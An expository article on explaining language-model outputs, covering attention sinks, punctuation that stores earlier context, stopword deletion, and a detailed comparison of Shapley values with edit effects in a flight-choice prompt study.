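Work on attention sinks shows that raw attention weights in models such as GPT-2 don't rank words by importance, because the largest weight can stay at the same position after the word there is erased. Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply doesn't justify such a ranking, but it allows for methods that use attention alongside other information. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that methods combining attention with gradients generally do better than attention alone. Scores that follow attention through all the layers also agree better with deletion scores than raw weights do.

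### Leaving the markers out

Researchers often exclude markers before reporting scores. Captum has an option for this, skip_tokens, and its tutorial uses it to leave out the start marker when explaining how Llama 2 continues "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". Integrated gradients then gives its highest score to "lives", so excluding the marker doesn't ensure that a word such as "lawyer" comes first.

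Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used a longer list of tokens. They asked Llama models to answer multiple-choice questions and then explain the answers, and tested whether the same prompt tokens mattered both times. The list includes the start-of-text marker, the markers around the speaker's name, the marker that ends a turn, and symbols for new lines and arrows. When running LIME, they kept these tokens in every altered prompt, and they left them out of the comparison.

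It is sensible to leave template markers out when comparing the scores for an answer with the scores for its explanation. Suppose a marker scores 10 for both, one word scores 1 for the answer and 0 for the explanation, and another word scores 0 for the answer and 1 for the explanation. The cosine similarity between the two lists of scores is 0.99 with the marker and 0 without it. Including the marker's high score, which every prompt shares, would hide the fact that the answer and the explanation depend on different words.

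The exclusion can also change the scores of the words that remain. Suppose the named word adds 1 to the output, and the command verb adds another 1, but only if a marker shows that the user is speaking. With $k$, $v$ and $m$ equal to 1 when the named word, the verb and the marker are present, the output is

$$f = k + m v$$

The Shapley values are 1 for the named word, ½ for the verb and ½ for the marker. If we calculate all three and then hide the marker, the named word ranks first. If we keep the marker in every prompt, as a skip list does, the output becomes $k + v$, and the two words tie at 1 because the verb gets the marker's ½. The tie is correct for how much each word matters within a fixed template, but the map doesn't show that the verb's effect depends on the marker.

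Such dependence is plausible in real chat models. Without the marker that ends the user's turn, a model might continue the user's message instead of answering it. Labels in the prompt can also matter, as in the Cassini example, and a skip list that included them would hide their effect.

Punctuation is a harder case, because a full stop or comma can store information about the words before it. Admoni and colleagues list punctuation among the excluded tokens in their main text, but say in an appendix that they kept it in the main experiments because it might reflect how the model reasons. The published correlations could depend on which rule they used.

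A researcher can avoid hiding these effects by removing or replacing each marker separately, measuring the change in the output, and reporting the result next to the map of the words. In the last example, removing the marker lowers the output from 2 to 1, as much as removing the verb does.

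## Punctuation that stores what came before it

A comma means little on its own, but a language model's internal state at the comma can contain a summary of the words before it. The state at each position starts as the embedding of the token written there, and every layer adds an update:

$$h_i^{(l+1)} = h_i^{(l)} + u_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the state at position $i$ after $l$ layers. The update $u_i^{(l)}$ depends on the states at position $i$ and all earlier positions. After a few layers, the state at a comma may therefore summarize the whole clause before it, and later tokens can attend to the comma instead of the individual words. A full stop works well for this because it is the first position whose state can depend on the complete sentence.

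*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found such summaries in Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. In a typical test story, John hates parties, Mark loves them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The text ends with "John feels very", and the researchers measured the logit of "excited" minus the logit of "nervous". They then used activation patching, saving the model's internal values from a run on a story with the opposite feelings about parties and inserting them into a run on the original story.

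| Values replaced | Change in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Phrases about parties, including their commas | −75% |
| The same phrases without the commas | −38% |
| The two commas alone | −37% |

The commas passed on about as much of the feeling as the words did. But the researchers had frozen the attention weights, so the model couldn't shift attention away from the altered commas. The commas might matter less in an ordinary run, where the model can do so.

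The summaries mattered more when irrelevant text followed the phrases. When the phrases ended in full stops and no irrelevant text followed them, patching the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase, it had 1.15 times the effect.

### Changing the comma and changing its state

A toy model shows why a comma can carry the answer without causing it. The text is "John hates parties, and tonight he has to go to one. He feels very". Let $w$ be −1 for "hates" and 1 for "loves". An early layer copies $w$ into the state at the comma, where we call it $s$, and later layers add the two:

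$$f = w + s$$

A positive $f$ favours "excited" and a negative one favours "nervous". We also assume that any other punctuation mark in the comma's place would store the same copy.

| Change | $w$ | $s$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Write "loves" instead of "hates" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Write a dash instead of the comma | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Keep the text, but insert the comma's state from the "loves" text | −1 | 1 | 0 |

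Replacing the comma with a dash tests whether the answer depends on which mark the user typed, and here it doesn't. Replacing the comma's internal state tests whether information that affects the answer passes through that position, and half of it does. An attribution over the typed tokens should therefore give all the credit to "hates", while an attribution over the internal states, taken after the copying, should split it equally between "hates" and the comma.

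Both attributions are right. But the comma's state encodes "hates" only if the user wrote "hates", so a reader who sees the comma shaded in the map of internal states would be wrong to conclude that the comma caused the answer. This mistake is easy to make with attention maps, because they label each weight with the typed token even though, after the first layer, the weights apply to states that already mix information from several tokens.

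Tigges and colleagues ran a similar test on real film reviews. They took reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b had classified correctly, and replaced the state at every comma with the average state of all the commas in the dataset. The average keeps only what commas have in common, so this removed what each particular comma had stored. Accuracy fell from 100 to 81 per cent, although every comma was still in the text. Removing only the part of the state that encodes sentiment lowered accuracy to 82 per cent when done at the commas and to 62 per cent when done at every position.

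Where the information sits also depends on the layer. *Contrastive Projection* (2026) follows it through Phi-2, a small model, which continues a prompt about a hot dog with "too spicy for the child". The experiment replaces the state at one position with the state from a matching prompt about a cold dog:

| Position | Continuation after a change at layer 2 | Continuation after a change at layer 20 |
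|---|---|---|
| "dog" | "panting heavily" | Still about food |
| "was" | "the hamburger" | "shivering in the cold" |

Changing the state at "hot" never mattered, because the first layer had already copied the word's meaning to "dog". So an attribution over the states at layer 2 should give "hot" almost no credit, even though replacing the written word with "cold" changes the phrase's meaning from a food to an animal.

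The same happens when models recall facts. In *Relation Before Entity* (2026), replacing the state at the entity's name changed the answer in 90 to 100 per cent of cases in early and middle layers, but in only 2 to 4 per cent in late layers. For the last token, the figure rose from about 2 per cent to between 88 and 97 per cent in late layers. The model predicts from the last position, so the information has to get there. A comma in the middle of a text has no such role, which makes the results of Tigges and colleagues more surprising.

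### Stored information that the model may not use

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested how much of the preceding text can be recovered from a model's state at a full stop. For each of seven models, including GPT-OSS-20b and Gemma-3-27b, they trained separate networks to reconstruct the text from that state. The networks recovered every simple sentence, such as "The spy helped the poet", word for word. They typically recovered more than 85 per cent of short lists of nouns and more than half of the more complex sentences. As McCoy and colleagues point out, this experiment can't show whether the original models use the information, because the newly trained networks extracted it.

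Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, compared different kinds of token in a similar way. They combined a token's states from all layers into one vector $e_i$ and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the earlier text from it. The token's score is

$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1} \mid e_i)$$

so a lower score means that the vector holds more of the context. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, punctuation and determiners such as "the" had the lowest average scores, while nouns had some of the highest. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that models use these minor tokens to collect the meaning of the text. Another possibility is that the state at a noun also has to represent the noun itself, which could make the context harder to extract.

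Poetry provides a clearer case of a model using what it has stored. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. After "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The model's internal state has components, called features, that correspond to particular words. The features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break after the first line.

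The researchers then suppressed these features and added one for "green". This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break. In a sample of 25 poems, adding a feature for "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70 per cent of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some.

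Other models store the rhyme at the line break without using it there. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In the largest model of each family, a simple classifier could predict the coming rhyme from the state at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced this state with the one from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the second lines switched to the new rhyme. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did. Replacing the state at the last word of the first line did change the rhyme in these two models, in every layer. *What's the Plan?* also changed rhymes by altering internal states in many models. Ma and Rui report that most of the open models in that study kept the plan at the last word too.

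### Erasing the states at full stops

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, tested how far three small models rely on punctuation. They fine-tuned GPT-2, DeepSeek and Gemma to answer "true", "false" or "unknown" to puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They then set the states at all full stops and question marks to zero in one layer at a time. A collapse in accuracy would show that those states were necessary. In the opposite test, they kept only those states and zeroed the rest to see whether the punctuation was sufficient to keep accuracy high.

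In GPT-2, punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in five of the 12 layers. In DeepSeek, it was both in only one of the 24 layers. In Gemma, it was sufficient in three layers but not necessary in any of those three.

GPT-2's result comes partly from the experiment's design. The example puzzles end with a question mark, and a model normally predicts from the last position, so the state at that position has to contain the answer in late layers, whatever the token is. When Chauhan and colleagues tested question marks and full stops separately in GPT-2, the question mark alone was necessary and sufficient in the last five layers. The full stops were necessary but not sufficient in the first five.

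Zeroing is also a drastic change. Keeping only the punctuation erases the state at the first token, where many heads put attention they don't need elsewhere, and this could explain some of the failures in DeepSeek and Gemma. In a gentler experiment, the researchers took the state at the first full stop in one prompt, after a sentence such as "Ben is purple", and inserted it after "Dave is nice" in another prompt. They then asked "Is Ben purple?"

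In GPT-2, this transferred the information most often at layer 4, where swapping the words of the sentence stopped working. In DeepSeek, the success rate rose from just over 20 to about 60 per cent at layer 4, then fell back to 20. In Gemma, it had almost no effect. This is better evidence that GPT-2 and DeepSeek move a sentence's content to its full stop, because each inserted state came from a normal prompt. It also confirms the difference between models, which Chauhan and colleagues think may be due to Gemma's training or to how much text each model can handle.

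### Removing the words themselves

Razzhigaev and colleagues also deleted minor words from two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and BABILong hides facts in up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. Stopwords are very common words, mostly function words. For the last column, GPT-4o removed only the words and marks it rated safe to delete. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

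| Benchmark and model | Original | No stopwords | No punctuation | Neither | No articles | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8 | 34.7 | 39.1 | 34.2 | 38.6 | 37.7 |
| MMLU, Mistral-7B | 42.3 | 35.9 | 41.1 | 35.0 | 41.3 | 39.2 |
| MMLU, Llama-3-8B | 43.0 | 36.5 | 41.9 | 35.1 | 41.5 | 40.3 |
| MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2 | 33.2 | 34.8 | 32.2 | 35.6 | 34.6 |
| BABILong, Llama-3.2-3B | 42.0 | 33.4 | 37.7 | 32.2 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
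| BABILong, Mistral-7B | 37.3 | 32.4 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 36.8 | 31.2 |
| BABILong, Llama-3-8B | 38.8 | 33.1 | 35.9 | 30.7 | 38.9 | 36.0 |
| BABILong, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.6 | 32.6 | 33.3 | 32.2 | 34.8 | 30.8 |

Deleting stopwords removed between a quarter and two fifths of the models' accuracy above chance on MMLU, where guessing gives 25 per cent. Deleting punctuation lowered scores by at most 1.4 points on MMLU but by 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, which fits the finding that full stops matter more over longer distances. Oddly, GPT-4o's careful deletions lowered Mistral's and Qwen's BABILong scores slightly more than deleting all the stopwords and punctuation did. GPT-4o may have changed something else while editing such long texts.

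These losses don't prove that the deleted tokens stored earlier context. Deleting a comma removes both the mark and a position where the model could have stored something, and it leaves a text unlike those in the model's training data. Some deletions also change the meaning, since standard stopword lists include "not".

Chokshi (2026), in *Lexical Prompt Compression for Large Language Models*, deleted stopwords other than negations and question words from 1,242 prompts to GPT-4o mini. The prompts became 29.6 per cent shorter, and the replies stayed close to those for the full prompts, with an average similarity of 0.913 on a scale where 1 means identical. High similarity doesn't establish that the replies were as accurate, because two long solutions to a mathematics problem can be almost identical and still end in different numbers.

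An older experiment suggests that much of the damage comes from the unfamiliar text. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, trained small models from scratch on articles in which the distant part of the context contained only content words. These models predicted words well beyond the deletions slightly better than a model trained on the full text, perhaps because they overfitted less. The function words had therefore added little information. Yet predictions became much worse when the researchers made such deletions only at test time, in a model trained on complete sentences.

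Function words matter more for grammar. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026) trained small GPT-2 models on text with and without function words. The models trained with them scored 72.7 per cent on BLiMP, the collection of sentence pairs that Yin and Neubig used, compared with 60.7 per cent for those trained without them.

Yang and colleagues also compared two ways of removing function words from the input of models trained with them. Masking left the words in place but blocked attention to and from them, so information stored there could not reach other words. Deleting the words did more harm than masking them, though the effects of masking varied more between runs. In these short sentences, losing the gaps between content words was worse than losing any stored information.

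Replacing one punctuation mark with another can leave the stored context intact. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* reports tests in which newlines replaced either function words and punctuation or the same number of content words. In OPT-1.3B, replacing prepositions did more damage than replacing content words at 16 of the 21 distances tested. Replacing punctuation did more damage than replacing content words at none of those distances, and at only one of 41 in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B combined. But a newline can store context too, as the rhymes show, so it may have stored the context in place of the comma, like the dash in the toy example. The results therefore don't show that punctuation is unimportant.

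## A choice between two flights

Adding line breaks to a prompt can also change a model's answer. Mohammadi (2024), in *Explaining Large Language Models Decisions Using Shapley Values*, asked a language model to choose between a cheap, slow flight and an expensive, fast one, then inserted up to 200 line breaks after the question. The probability of choosing the expensive flight sometimes rose above 60 per cent and then fell almost to zero, with no visible pattern.

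Mohammadi also computed Shapley values for the words of the prompt in three Llama 2 chat models. In the largest model, "flights" and the word "Flight" in front of each option scored highest. The opening "The" scored almost as high as the price of the expensive flight. Mohammadi called this token noise, meaning that words with little information about the options unduly influence the choice. This would be a problem for market researchers who use language models in place of survey respondents.

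But a Shapley value is an average over mostly incomplete prompts, so a high score for "The" doesn't mean the word has much influence in the complete one. In November 2026, Mohammadi released a heavily revised version of the study. It uses newer models and also measures the effect of changing the wording, formatting or price in a complete prompt.

### The word game and the edit game

The new prompt asks which flight from Chicago to Atlanta the model prefers. Flight A costs $200 and takes 5 hours, while Flight B costs $350 and takes 2 hours. The last line asks for a single letter, "A or B." Mohammadi tested four models that anyone can download: Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemma 4 31B, Gemma 4 12B, and Muse Glimmer. Meta released Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters, in August 2026, according to the Hugging Face post *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

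Mohammadi switched off the models' written reasoning, or set it to the lowest level in Muse Glimmer, so that the first token of the reply would be the answer. The score is the log-odds of "A" against "B":

$$f(x) = \log p(\text{A} \mid x) - \log p(\text{B} \mid x)$$

The log-odds are 0 when the two letters are equally likely, positive when "A" is more likely and negative when "B" is. Each increase of 1 multiplies the ratio of the probability of "A" to that of "B" by about 2.7. The log-odds compare "A" with "B", so the foil is "B". Counting only the two letters, Muse Glimmer gives "A" a probability of 0.438, so its log-odds are −0.25.

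Shapley values are computed over a set of players, and Mohammadi used two such sets. In the word game, the players are the 49 pieces of the prompt: its words, line breaks, some punctuation marks, and the two prices and two travel times, each counted as one piece. An underscore replaces a missing word, while missing line breaks and punctuation disappear. The scores divide up the difference in log-odds between the full prompt and a prompt with every piece missing. There are more than 500 trillion possible shortened prompts, so Mohammadi estimated the scores from 1,000 random orders of the pieces.

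In the edit game, the players are changes to a complete prompt. Ten of them keep the meaning the same, such as writing "is priced at" for "costs", "Option" for "Flight", or semicolons for the commas after the prices. The eleventh changes the price of Flight A from $200 to $350. The reference input is the original prompt, so every prompt is one that a person might send. Mohammadi ran all 2,048 combinations. Mohammadi excluded two other rewordings, including "would you choose" for "do you prefer", because they might change the meaning.

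### The share of credit for prices and times

To summarise the word game, Mohammadi adds up the sizes of the scores for the prices and travel times and divides by the total for all pieces. The result is the attribute share:

$$q = \frac{\sum_{i \in A} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|}$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the Shapley value of piece $i$, and $A$ is the set of the two prices and two travel times. In Muse Glimmer, the share is 11.2 per cent. The "B." at the end of the answer instruction has the largest score in magnitude, −1.30, followed by the label "B:" before the second flight, at −0.95. The $200 price scores only 0.19.

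Mohammadi repeated the calculation for 16 versions of the question, which combine two possible prices and two possible travel times for each flight. The last column of this table follows from the median shares:

| Model | Median attribute share | Average price or time, relative to the average other piece |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 19.1% | 2.7 |
| Muse Glimmer | 8.6% | 1.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.7% | 6.8 |
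| Gemma 4 12B | 26.3% | 4.0 |

These shares look low partly because the prices and times are only four of the 49 pieces. If every piece had the same score, their share would be 4/49, or 8.2 per cent. The other words dilute the share, just as the irrelevant passage diluted the hit ratio in the password test. On average, each price or time piece scores almost seven times as high as each of the other pieces in the larger Gemma model, but hardly any higher in Muse Glimmer.

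Even Muse Glimmer, despite its share, uses the flights' prices and times to choose. In ten of the 16 versions, one flight is better in price or time and at least as good in the other. All four models favoured the better flight in all ten, and Muse Glimmer gave it a probability of at least 91 per cent each time.

The share also depends on how the prompt is divided. Mohammadi tried two coarser divisions with Qwen. One splits the prompt into ten phrases, which puts "with a total travel time of" in the same piece as "5 hours". The other keeps the four prices and times separate and combines everything else into a single piece.

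| Division of the prompt | Pieces | Median attribute share | Share if all pieces scored the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words, punctuation and line breaks | 49 | 19.1% | 8.2% |
| Phrases | 10 | 40.8% | 40% |
| Four values and the rest | 5 | 64.7% | 80% |

The prices and times get more than twice an equal share with 49 pieces, almost exactly an equal share with ten, and less than an equal share with five. The model and the questions are the same in every row, so a researcher could argue that prices and times matter a little or a lot, depending on the number of pieces.

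The placeholder had a smaller effect on the total. Leaving missing words blank instead of marking them with underscores raised Qwen's median share from 19.1 to 24.6 per cent, and five sets of random tokens gave shares between 19.4 and 23.3 per cent. Individual scores were less stable. Each of these alternatives changed the sign of between 25 and 29 per cent of the pieces' scores, so a word that seemed to favour the first flight could seem to favour the second. Explaining the probability of "A" instead of the log-odds lowered the share to 16.4 per cent, and explaining the logarithm of that probability raised it to 24.2 per cent.

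### Why the letter "B" ranks first

The reference input, a prompt made of underscores, can explain why "B." has the highest score in Muse Glimmer. The scores of the 49 pieces add up to a shift of more than 3 log-odds towards "B" from that input to the full prompt. The full prompt is at −0.25, so the reference input must favour "A" by about 3 log-odds or more, a probability of at least 95 per cent.

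So these scores explain why Muse Glimmer is nearly undecided between the flights, whereas it would almost always answer "A" to a row of underscores. The pieces that introduce "B" as a possible answer are a sensible explanation. Restoring only the "B." to the row of underscores shifts the log-odds by −4.94, enough to make "B" the more likely answer. Restoring only the "A:" shifts them by just 0.25, perhaps because "A" was already the likely answer.

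Most readers would want to know why the model slightly favours the fast flight over the cheap one. The $200 price and the 2-hour journey are the obvious candidates for explaining that preference. The low attribute share doesn't rule them out, because it comes from a different comparison, one involving underscores.

### Three measures of one word

Mohammadi also published each piece's left-out effect and its effect alone, which is the change when only that piece returns to the prompt of underscores. Here are some of the results for Muse Glimmer, where positive numbers favour "A":

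| Piece | Effect alone | Shapley value | Left-out effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" (Flight A) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1.88 |
| "5 hours" (Flight A) | 0.25 | −0.20 | −1.94 |
| "$350" (Flight B) | −0.25 | −0.03 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" (Flight B) | 0.06 | −0.37 | −2.31 |
| "B:" (label) | −3.88 | −0.95 | −1.75 |
| "B." (instruction) | −4.94 | −1.30 | −2.00 |
| "Which" | −0.31 | −0.27 | 0.00 |
| "of" before "5 hours" | 0.75 | −0.04 | −1.38 |

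Removing "$200" from the full prompt lowers the probability of the cheap flight from 44 to 11 per cent, ten times the effect that its Shapley value suggests. Removing "5 hours" raises the probability to 84 per cent. By this measure, the prices and times matter about as much as the letter "B", and "2 hours" matters more. The attribute share rises from 11 to about 25 per cent if we calculate it from left-out effects.

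The prices and times have low Shapley values because they need context. "$200" can only count in favour of Flight A if the model can tell that it is the price of Flight A and compare it with something. Suppose a price has an effect $c$, but only when $m$ other pieces are present. In a random order, the price comes after all $m$ of them once in every $m+1$ orders, so its Shapley value is

$$\phi = \frac{c}{m+1}$$

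With nine such pieces, an effect of 1.9 becomes a Shapley value of 0.19. Real prompts are less all-or-nothing, but a word's Shapley value still shrinks whenever its effect depends on many others. The letter "B", in contrast, has its largest effect when almost everything else is missing.

In the full prompt, the $350 price makes the cheap flight more attractive, as expected, and removing it lowers the log-odds of "A" by 1.50. But its Shapley value is slightly negative, probably because in many fragments it acts as an unexplained number near the letter "B" rather than as a high price.

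The two function words in the table differ in the same way. "Which" has a larger Shapley value than "$200", but replacing it with an underscore in the full prompt changes nothing, so its score comes entirely from incomplete prompts. "Of" has a Shapley value close to zero, yet replacing it in "a total travel time of 5 hours" shifts the log-odds by 1.38. The model depends on this function word, or at least reacts to the underscore in its place, but the Shapley value doesn't reflect this.

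Across the 16 flight questions, the median rank correlation between Shapley values and left-out effects was 0.46 to 0.62, depending on the model. Between Shapley values and the effects of words alone, it was only 0.20 to 0.38. The three measures agree much better in the edit game, with correlations of 0.59 to 0.81, probably because every prompt in that game is complete.

### Blank lines, rewordings and a new price

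Mohammadi also changed the formatting of the complete prompt. Adding five blank lines after the question lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheap flight from 0.915 to 0.593. Adding four zero-width spaces, which take up no room on the screen, raised Muse Glimmer's probability from 0.438 to 0.531. The change in Gemma was much larger, at 2.0 log-odds compared with 0.37, but only the change in Muse Glimmer reversed which flight was more likely.

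In the larger Gemma model, changing the number of line breaks moved the log-odds over a range of 5.19, but the probability of the cheap flight stayed close to zero throughout. Someone who looked only at the model's choices would have noticed nothing, because a large effect on the log-odds matters in practice only if the choice is close.

These effects show that the model really does depend on formatting, since they come from changing complete prompts. An importance score for the original prompt couldn't have revealed the effect of the zero-width spaces, because that prompt doesn't contain any.

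The edit game puts such changes on the same scale as a change in price. The table gives the median size of the Shapley values over the 16 flight questions, in log-odds. It includes the strongest of the ten minor edits for each model:

| Change | Qwen 3.8 27B | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reply with one" for "Answer with a single" | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
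| "Option" for "Flight" | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| "these" for "the following" | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Parentheses around "A or B" | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| One blank line after the question | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| New price for Flight A | 3.88 | 1.51 | 9.42 | 9.74 |
| Price change relative to all ten edits added together | 1.4 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

Changing the price had five to thirty times the effect of the strongest minor edit. But in Muse Glimmer, the effects of all ten minor edits added up to nearly the same amount as the effect of the price change. This comparison has the same weakness as the attribute share, because a longer list of edits would have a larger total. Qwen's smallest values are also unreliable, since its log-odds could differ by up to 0.31 when Mohammadi measured the same prompt in different ways.

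Mohammadi then used each model's answers to all 16 questions to calculate how many dollars it would pay to save an hour of travel. Across the 1,024 combinations of the ten minor edits, the amount ranged from $47 to $86 for Muse Glimmer, $50 to $65 for Qwen, $44 to $57 for Gemma 4 31B and $45 to $60 for Gemma 4 12B.

For comparison, Mohammadi told the models to answer as a budget-conscious consumer who compares prices. In Muse Glimmer, this lowered the value of an hour from $61 to $46, a smaller change than the range across equivalent wordings. In Gemma 4 31B, it lowered the value from $51 to $25, far outside the range that rewording produced. A market researcher would therefore have much more reason to worry about wording in Muse Glimmer than in Gemma.

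Other research finds real sensitivity to wording. *Brittlebench* (2026) reports that typos and changes in spacing lower accuracy by several percentage points, and that the best commercial models lose about as much accuracy from small changes as open models do. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* compared 50 open models and found that supervised fine-tuning (further training on example answers) makes models less sensitive.

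### When "only $200" backfires

A single word can also have opposite effects in equivalent prompts. In the 2024 study, Mohammadi wrote "only" before the price of the expensive flight, and Llama 2 chose that flight more often. The increase disappeared when Mohammadi also replaced "Flight" with "Option" and "Costs" with "Priced at", although it had looked like a framing effect, the human tendency to choose differently when someone describes the same option more favourably.

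The new version tests "only" before the lower price, so that Flight A "costs only $200". Mohammadi measured the effect of adding the word in each of the 1,024 wordings. Positive numbers mean that "only" makes the cheap flight more likely:

| Model | Effect in the original wording | Wordings where the cheap flight becomes less likely | No change | More likely | Shapley value of "only" in the word game |
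|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | −0.38 | 334 | 557 | 133 | −0.04 |
| Muse Glimmer | 0.38 | 429 | 248 | 347 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −3.44 | 1,021 | 0 | 3 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 4 12B | −1.00 | 994 | 7 | 23 | 0.31 |

In Muse Glimmer, "only" makes the model more likely to choose the cheap flight in the original wording, but it has the opposite effect in more wordings than not. Someone who tested a single prompt would have found a framing effect that depends on details such as a semicolon. In the two Gemma models, "only $200" makes the cheap flight less likely to be chosen in almost every wording, which is the reverse of the expected effect. The same happened when the cheap flight was Flight B, so a preference for one letter can't explain it.

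The word game doesn't show this. In Gemma 4 31B, adding "only" to the complete prompt changes the log-odds by −3.44, which divides the odds of the cheap flight by more than 30, but the word's Shapley value is 0.09, with a standard error just as large. In Gemma 4 12B, the Shapley value is clearly positive even though the word has a negative effect in 97 per cent of the wordings. The two games don't make quite the same change, since the word game replaces a missing "only" with an underscore. Still, these Shapley values would mislead a reader who used them to decide whether to write "only".

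### How much of the wording's credit is real

If a high word score reflected dependence on wording, rewording the high-scoring parts should change the answer most. Mohammadi compared the effect of each minor edit with the total score of the words it altered. The median rank correlation was between 0.07 and 0.27 in the four models, so the word scores barely predicted which edits mattered. In Muse Glimmer, for example, the two "Flight" labels scored only 0.03 and 0.01 in the word game for the original prompt, but replacing them with "Option" was one of the two strongest minor edits over the 16 questions.

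This counts against one of the uses Mohammadi proposed in 2024, finding the highest-scoring words and rewriting them to remove an unwanted effect. Rewriting "Flight" and "Costs" did change Llama 2's choice. But Mohammadi didn't report a comparison with rewriting low-scoring words, which might have worked just as well.

The new results support part of the original claim about token noise. Formatting and wording do affect these models' choices, and in Muse Glimmer they can reverse a close one. In that model, 89 per cent of the credit falls outside the prices and times, but equal scores would put 92 per cent there anyway, and the most prominent pieces, the two "B"s, get much of their credit from the use of a reference input that nearly always leads to "A". The 89 per cent therefore doesn't measure the effect of formatting and wording, and no single percentage can separate real dependence from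 these choices of method. The best available estimate comes from the edits, where even the strongest harmless rewording had between about a thirtieth and a fifth of the effect of a new price.

Mohammadi's recommendations have changed accordingly. In 2024, Mohammadi recommended reporting Shapley values as a standard part of such studies, much like confidence intervals. In the new version, Mohammadi recommends reporting the effects of individual wording changes first, and adding Shapley values only if researchers want to know how credit is divided, along with the pieces, reference input and scale used to calculate them. Mohammadi also accepts that labels, instructions and connecting words can help communicate the task, so their credit isn't necessarily noise.

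The survey *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (2025) overstates this finding. It cites Mohammadi for the claim that high weights on uninformative parts of a prompt go along with incorrect responses. Mohammadi's 2024 study couldn't have shown this, because a choice between a cheap flight and a fast one has no correct answer.

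## Two cases in which the unexpected words were tested by changing them

In Mohammadi's flight prompts, a word's importance score poorly predicted the effect of rewriting it. Two other teams noticed high scores on words they hadn't expected, then changed those words to see whether the model behaved differently. Leap Laboratories, an AI interpretability company, changed words in a single prompt. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, changed words in the text used to train a model.

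### What John thinks is in the box

Leap's PIZZA (Rumbelow, 2024) is a free library for scoring prompts, including prompts to models available only through an API. Rumbelow introduced it with a puzzle for GPT-3.5. Mary puts an apple in a box labelled "pencils", and John enters the room. The model has to say, in one word, what John thinks is in the box. The expected answer is "pencils", but GPT-3.5 got it wrong.

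PIZZA deletes or replaces parts of the prompt and measures how much the probability or the meaning of the original reply changes. To save time, it can use hierarchical perturbation, a method Cooper, Arandjelović and Harrison developed for images in *Believe The HiPe* (2021). The method first alters large, overlapping chunks of the input. It then splits the chunks that score above the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores so far, alters the smaller pieces, and repeats. A token's score is the sum of the effects of all the chunks that contained it.

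| Part of the prompt | Score of each token |
|---|---|
| Mary puts an apple | 0.32, 0.25, 0.15, 0.36 |
| in the box. The | 0.18, 0.18, 0.08, 0.08, 0.08 |
| box is labelled 'pencils'. John | 0.09 throughout |
| enters the room. What does he think is | 0.03 throughout |
| in the box? | 0.30, 0.13, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Answer in 1 word. | 0.14, 0.26, 0.27, 0.31, 0.16 |

The box contains an apple, and "apple" has the highest score of all. The instruction to answer in one word outscores only the box's label, although Rumbelow said it outscored the contents. When the team changed the instruction, GPT-3.5 answered correctly.

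The low score for the label "pencils" may be accurate, even though that word should have decided the answer. PIZZA explains the reply the model gave, and the obvious wrong reply is "apple". The label counts against that reply, so deleting it should hardly make "apple" less likely. The score is also unlikely to belong to "pencils" alone, because nine consecutive tokens have exactly 0.09, probably because hierarchical perturbation never split that chunk.

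The instruction could score high simply because removing it changes the reply's format. Without "in 1 word", the model might begin its reply with "John thinks", which would make the original one-word reply improbable even if the model reached the same conclusion. Scoring "apple" against "pencils" as the foil would reduce this effect.

### Why the corrected answer is weak evidence

The new instruction may have changed the model's conclusion, but this is one edit to one prompt. GPT-3.5's replies are partly random, so a second run of the original prompt might also have produced the right answer. The map also gives "Mary" 0.32, slightly more than any token in the instruction. If the scores predict which edits affect the reply, changing "Mary" to "Susan" should affect it too, although it makes no difference to the puzzle. Rumbelow doesn't report trying this.

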